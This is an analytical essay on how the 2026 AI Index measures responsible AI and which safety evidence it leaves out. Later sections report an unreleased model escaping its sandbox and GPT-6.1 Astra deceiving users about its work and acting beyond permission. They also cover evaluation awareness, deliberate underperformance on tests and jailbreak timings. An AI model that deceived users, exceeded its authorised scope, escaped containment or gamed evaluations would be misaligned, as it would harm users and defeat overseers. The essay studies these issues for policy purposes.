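The average score in McKinsey's assessment rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Asia-Pacific, which here includes India but not China, scored highest at 2.5, and North America and Latin America scored lowest at 2.2. The two years aren't quite comparable because McKinsey added a fifth area, the control of AI agents. Organisations scored relatively low in that area, so the average for the original four areas may have risen by more than 0.3.

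Maturity measures whether an organisation has procedures, and respondents judge this for their own employers. McKinsey also reports that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI are more mature and get more value from AI, and treats this as evidence that the spending pays off. But company size could explain much of this link. Among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to spend at least $25 million, while most with under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Large companies also have more staff to write policies and more places to use AI.

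The survey barely covers technical safety. The closest item is probably the risk of AI systems taking autonomous or unintended actions, an item added in the latest survey. This risk was relevant to 44% of respondents, but only 29% were actively working to reduce it.

### A rise in incidents that rests on 38 organisations

In both years, 8% of surveyed organisations reported an AI incident. Stanford HAI nevertheless writes that organisations "reported an increase in the number of AI-related incidents", because more of the affected organisations reported three to five incidents.

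Eight per cent of 500 is about 40 organisations. Thirty-eight is the only number close to 40 that fits all the published percentages, including those on how well organisations responded, so the last column below uses it.

| Incidents reported | 2024 | 2025 | Organisations in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% | 11 |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% | 19 |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% | 5 |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% | 3 |
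| Unknown | 5% | 0% | 0 |

Of the 38 organisations, 19 (50%) had three to five incidents. If the share had stayed at its 2024 level of 30%, the number would have been about 11, so the reported increase amounts to about eight organisations. Even if the 38 were a random sample, the 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, and the 2024 figure has its own margin, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

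The average number of incidents per affected organisation barely changed, from 4.3 in 2024 to 4.4 in 2025. These estimates take the middle of each range, count "10 or more" as 12 and leave out the unknowns. More organisations had more than two incidents, but fewer had ten or more. McKinsey concludes that the frequency of incidents "remains stable", while Stanford HAI concludes the opposite. McKinsey's reading fits the data better.

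The share of organisations rating their incident response "excellent" or "good" fell from 67% to 42%. This is a larger change and less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from the same 38 organisations.

Another answer suggests that respondents don't use the word "incident" consistently. A quarter said their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But only 8% reported any incidents in either year, so most of that quarter had none to reduce, unless they were thinking of a longer period or problems too small to report elsewhere in the survey.

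### Governance roles did not grow by 17%

A chart in the chapter shows that the share of organisations giving AI-specific governance roles the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%, an increase of three percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms. In the chapter highlights, Stanford HAI writes that "AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025", but 17% is the new share, not the growth rate, and the survey didn't count the roles themselves.

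A three-point change in a survey of 500 organisations is about 15 organisations, which could be due to chance. The shift towards risk and compliance departments was twice as large, from 13% to 19%, but the editors left it out of the highlights.

The figure next to it in the highlights is much stronger. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, too large a drop to be chance in a sample of this size. More organisations now say they have a policy, but those policies could vary enormously in what they require and whether anyone follows them.

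### Counting AI safety institutes

The chapter's only country data specifically about safety is a map of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Stanford HAI took it from a 2025 list by the non-profit All Tech Is Human. It describes the institutes in the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel as fully operational, and those in India and France as launched. Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil have institutes in development, while Kenya and Australia belong to the international network without having one.

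Some of these entries were out of date or wrong when the 2026 edition appeared:

- The US Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The AI Index still uses the old name.
- Canada and South Korea both launched their institutes in November 2024, so they belong with the countries that already have one. That raises the count from seven to nine.
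- The AI Index gives France's institute as Current AI, which is a partnership to fund AI in the public interest. The French safety institute is INESIA, which the government set up in early 2025.

Even a correct count of these bodies would be weak evidence of safety, because a new office with a handful of staff counts as much as an institute that tests the leading models before release. The bodies also have different powers. The EU's AI Office evaluates models and can enforce the law, while most of the institutes can only advise. Each institute's budget, number of technical staff, and number of models tested before release would be much more informative.

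### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The chapter's country comparisons on privacy and fairness use the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), a project of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Researchers in 138 countries answered its questions between November 2023 and February 2024, and each country received scores from 0 to 100. Stanford HAI mapped the scores for data protection, bias, gender equality and cultural diversity. It reports when the data was collected and warns that a low score may mean a country has little AI to govern rather than little interest in governing it.

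The data were about two years old when the 2026 edition came out, and they predate the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The map of protection against bias therefore leaves out the most important recent law on the subject. In the second edition of GIRAI, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found 76 cases since the first edition in which a country's rules on some topic had become enforceable, and the AI Act accounts for 51 of them.

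The new edition came out in July 2026, too late for that year's AI Index. It covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025, and makes three changes that matter for anyone using the scores:

- It records whether rules are binding. In developing countries, 78% of the rules it found were not, compared with 42% in developed countries.
- It looks for evidence that governments carry out their policies, and found it in 55% of cases. The most common activity was training courses and workshops, in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies.
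- It lowers a country's score if there is credible evidence that the government itself uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy, such as mass biometric surveillance. The researchers found such evidence in 35 countries, including China, France, the UK and the United States.

These changes make the scores much more useful than a count of policies. Almost every government has made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was only about 35.

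Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a secretive government may escape the penalty that a more open one receives, because journalists and campaigners can more easily expose misuse in an open country. A government with serious violations can also score fairly well on everything else.

The weights are odd for anyone interested in safety, because a country's policy on AI safety and security counts as much as its share of energy from low-carbon sources. Government policy makes up 60% of the score, the work of civil society groups 10%, and general conditions in the country, such as the price of phones and other devices, 30%. AI safety and security policy is one of four policy indicators in one of five equally weighted areas, so it contributes 3% of the total before any penalty (60% ÷ 4 ÷ 5). Low-carbon energy is one of two general conditions in another area, so it also contributes 3% (30% ÷ 2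 ÷ 5).

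## Safety evidence that the report does not count

The responsible AI chapter of the 2026 AI Index leaves out, or mentions only in passing, much of the evidence that specialists use to judge whether an advanced model is safe. It has almost nothing on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people want, and nothing on the structured safety arguments that developers have begun to write. It also doesn't report what specialist testers have found.

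These gaps matter because developers now act on the evidence that the report leaves out. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests, and no measure in the AI Index would show why.

### What the 2026 edition covers

Stanford HAI mentions alignment testing in only one sentence of the chapter, acknowledging that the leading developers do it. The chapter describes safety as the part of responsible AI where institutions have grown fastest, and supports this with a map of government safety institutes. It doesn't report any of the institutes' results.

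Some of those results come closer to measuring safety progress than anything in the chapter. The UK's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, four months before the AI Index came out. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. For questions about biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and two models are too few to show a trend. But the time an expert needs to break a safeguard is a good measure of protection, and researchers could track it every year.

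The chapter also omits two well-known independent testing groups that study different aspects of risk. METR measures ability by estimating the length of tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research builds scenarios in which a model could gain something by deceiving people, and observes how it behaves.

Other chapters fill only a few of these gaps. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the second chapter of the same edition, has headings for six tests of AI agents, none of them METR's. One of the six is Cybench, which therefore counts as a test of capability in the second chapter and of responsible AI in the third. The second chapter also has a section on the safety of self-driving cars and describes their early records as promising.

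That chapter describes general weaknesses of benchmarks, including tests that have become too easy, questions that leak into training data, and models that score worse in independent testing than their developers reported. In the same chapter, the AI Index states that it assumes company-reported results are accurate.

One of the report's warnings may be overstated. Stanford HAI writes that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, along with 9% of those in the safety test AIR-Bench. But the chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, the error rate for either full test could be much lower.

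### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework is a company's own rulebook for severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

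Counting such frameworks would reveal little about safety, because the company writes the rules, can change them and judges the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. A statistic could still record useful details, such as which models reached a threshold and whether anyone outside the company checked.

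A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. In AI, the main claim might be that a model can't reach the internet during training. The developer would break this into smaller claims about the network, the model's permissions and the monitoring, and give evidence for each. Reviewers would then look for the weakest claim.

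OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI then called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November it had introduced them, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release.

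The AI Index's usual methods don't suit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Averaging scores for the parts of a safety case makes no sense, because one false claim can defeat the whole argument, however strong the rest is. The editors could instead count how many leading models have a published safety case and how many of those cases an outside reviewer has examined.

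### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On August 18, before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to eWeek, the model had accessed outside systems during a test of its hacking abilities, and the pause applied to the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned.

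OpenAI kept releasing models it had already trained. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, in both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dropped the release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas:

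- Deception. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
- Scope authorization. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The two faults are especially dangerous together. An agent with both, asked to tidy up a shared folder, might delete a colleague's files and then report that it had only renamed them. The user would have no reason to look for a backup while the files could still be recovered.

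OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped them to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but behaved worse, so alignment doesn't automatically improve with capability. More encouragingly, OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public got the model, and the company cancelled a release because of it. OpenAI has also said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so the model might have passed under the standards of a year earlier, even though it would still have behaved worse than its predecessor.

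Almost none of this would show up in the AI Index:

| Measure | What it would record |
| --- | --- |
| Responsible AI papers | Nothing |
| Reporting table | Nothing, because it covers released models |
| AI Incident Database | Probably nothing, unless the model also caused harm or a near miss outside the tests |
| OECD's incident monitor | Perhaps a hazard, which the AI Index leaves out of its chart |
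| Other groups' safety scores | Nothing, because outsiders couldn't test the model |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Nothing directly, because it scores what companies disclose about released flagship models |
| Count of notable models released | Possibly one fewer |

The last row comes from the first chapter of the 2026 edition, where Stanford HAI reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. A cancelled release could lower that count, but readers couldn't distinguish it from the release of a model that was late or too expensive.

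The AI Index has no measure of harm that developers prevented. Its incident counts come from the AI Incident Database, where the July breach of Hugging Face adds one to the total, but a decision that prevented harm by holding back a model adds nothing.

Counting cancelled releases wouldn't solve this. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, but companies can also drop models without announcing it. A company with no cancellations might train its models very carefully or hardly test them. To make the case useful as data, OpenAI would need to publish both models' scores on the same alignment tests and the score it required for release.

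### How old the evidence is

According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the latest edition came out on April 13, 2026. The next edition would be the first that could cover the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. If it also comes out in April, it will appear more than six months after the decision.

The data in the 2026 edition vary widely in age. The last column of this table assumes that the next edition will appear in April 2027.

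| Evidence | Period it covers | Age in April 2026 | Age in April 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database count | January to December 2025 | 3–15 months | 15–27 months |
| McKinsey survey | December 2025 to January 2026 | 3–4 months | 15–16 months |
| Country scores for responsible AI | November 2023 to February 2024 | 26–29 months | 38–41 months |
| User ratings of chatbots | March 2026 | 1 month | 13 months |

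A delay does little harm to a series that changes slowly, such as the number of conference papers, but it matters much more for the behaviour of leading models. The newest OpenAI model in the 2026 reporting table is GPT-5.2, but by the end of September OpenAI had released three GPT-6 models and cancelled a fourth. Someone using the table to choose a model in December 2026 would mostly be reading about products that had been replaced.

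Stanford HAI warns that its scores describe early 2026 and that newer models may have surpassed them. A short update every autumn would help, at least for the reporting table, which is small. The team already plans to update its Global AI Vibrancy Tool by the end of the year.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make safety scores misleading, because a model might behave well in the test and differently in ordinary use. The AI Index discusses many reasons to distrust benchmarks, but its section on benchmarking doesn't include this one.

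In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random test and one random real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison score was 0.92.

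In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognising a test changes how a model acts. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned being tested, and more when the researchers removed that awareness, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

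The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A simple formula shows what this can do to a published score, if a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

published rate of bad behaviour = share of tests it doesn't recognise × its real rate of bad behaviour

Here are two imaginary models:

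| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests it recognises | 50% | 90% |
| Real rate of bad behaviour | 10% | 20% |
| Published rate | 50% × 10% = 5% | 10% × 20% = 2% |

The newer model behaves badly twice as often as the older one in real use, but its published rate is less than half the older model's. A yearly chart of published rates would therefore show an improvement.

Tests of dangerous abilities can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test of its hacking skills might deliberately do badly. A test of everyday facts is less vulnerable, because a model can't answer a question correctly just by knowing that it is being tested.

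A bad result is therefore usually more informative than a good one. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on OpenAI's alignment tests, and if it recognised some of them and behaved better as a result, its real behaviour would have been even worse. But a model may also misbehave because it sees that a scenario is fake and treats it as a game, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.

Developers can reduce the problem by studying real use, as OpenAI did when it measured deception in ChatGPT traffic. The responsible AI chapter describes one outside study of real conversations, in which researchers analysed over 35,000 excerpts that users of the companion app Replika shared online. Those users chose what to post, so the sample can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. The AI Index could at least label which scores come from tests and which from real use, and report any measurement of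 evaluation awareness next to a model's score.

### Three other ways to track safety

Three other projects collect safety evidence that the AI Index mostly lacks. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, for which it gathered the HELM scores by developer. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence for governments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorts ways of reducing risk into common categories and has a section on what companies disclose.

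| Project | What it observes | Who judges | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' policies, test results and answers to a survey | A panel of outside experts | Three editions from December 2024 to December 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Published research on capabilities, risks and safeguards | More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them |
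| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Proposed safeguards and company disclosures | Researchers, with help from language models | A database rather than a yearly report |

In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

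These grades can include evidence that a count would miss, such as whether a safety framework has convincing thresholds. But they depend on the panel's standards, so a company could improve and still keep the same grade if the experts came to expect more. Companies also get credit for disclosing plans, which may differ from what they do under pressure.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that reliable testing before release had become harder. Its great advantage is that it explains how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. But it gives no scores, so readers can't chart its conclusions over time or use them to compare companies as they could with grades.

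The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a database of 2,206 proposed safeguards from 47 documents. The team found the documents by screening over 12,000 records and asking experts for suggestions. About half of the documents date from 2025. They average 47 safeguards each, so many of the safeguards probably overlap.

The database covers proposed safeguards, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that it doesn't show which safeguards organisations use or how well they work. The team suggests applying the same categories to company disclosures. That would show which safeguards companies say they have, but whether those safeguards work would need to be tested separately. A yearly count could show, for example, that most developers monitor their agents but few let outsiders check the results.

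The AI Safety Index is the most useful of the three for comparing companies, while the *International AI Safety Report* is better for understanding a risk. Neither can replace the AI Index's long series of yearly counts, but the editors could easily cite both in the responsible AI chapter.

### What the new laws make developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer has to:

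- publish a safety framework and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside testers
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger

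The law defines catastrophic risk by the scale of harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework uses a similar test, which covers a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

California's SB 53 has already changed what companies write. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's rules. The framework includes people losing control of an AI system among its risks, unlike the AI Index's definition of safety. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, partly because that document can define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal computing thresholds. Anyone counting companies' frameworks would have to decide whether to count these two documents as one or two.

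Even so, SB 53 would probably not have made the GPT-6.1 Astra decision public. A developer must publish a model report when it deploys a new model, and OpenAI never released this one. The law counts deception by a model as a critical incident only when the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state might learn about a similar case from the summaries on internal use, which the public doesn't see.

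It is too early to say how well the law works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check. But the report treats several basic choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so these choices will matter beyond California.

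The EU's rules for general-purpose models require more but make less of it public. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents for regulators. Developers of the most powerful models also have to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but the public may see only a summary. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge them by.

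Both systems could still provide yearly figures. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. The AI Index could use the total, but couldn't match incidents to particular models or calculate a rate for each company. The total would also be small, so several reports about one widely used model could look like a trend.

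The model reports are more promising because companies publish them under their own names. Each year the editors could record what share of new frontier models had outside testing before release, what share crossed one of the developer's own risk thresholds, and what share had a developer that published results from alignment tests. With perhaps ten models a year, one company's decision would move each figure by 10 percentage points, so the editors should list the models next to the percentages.
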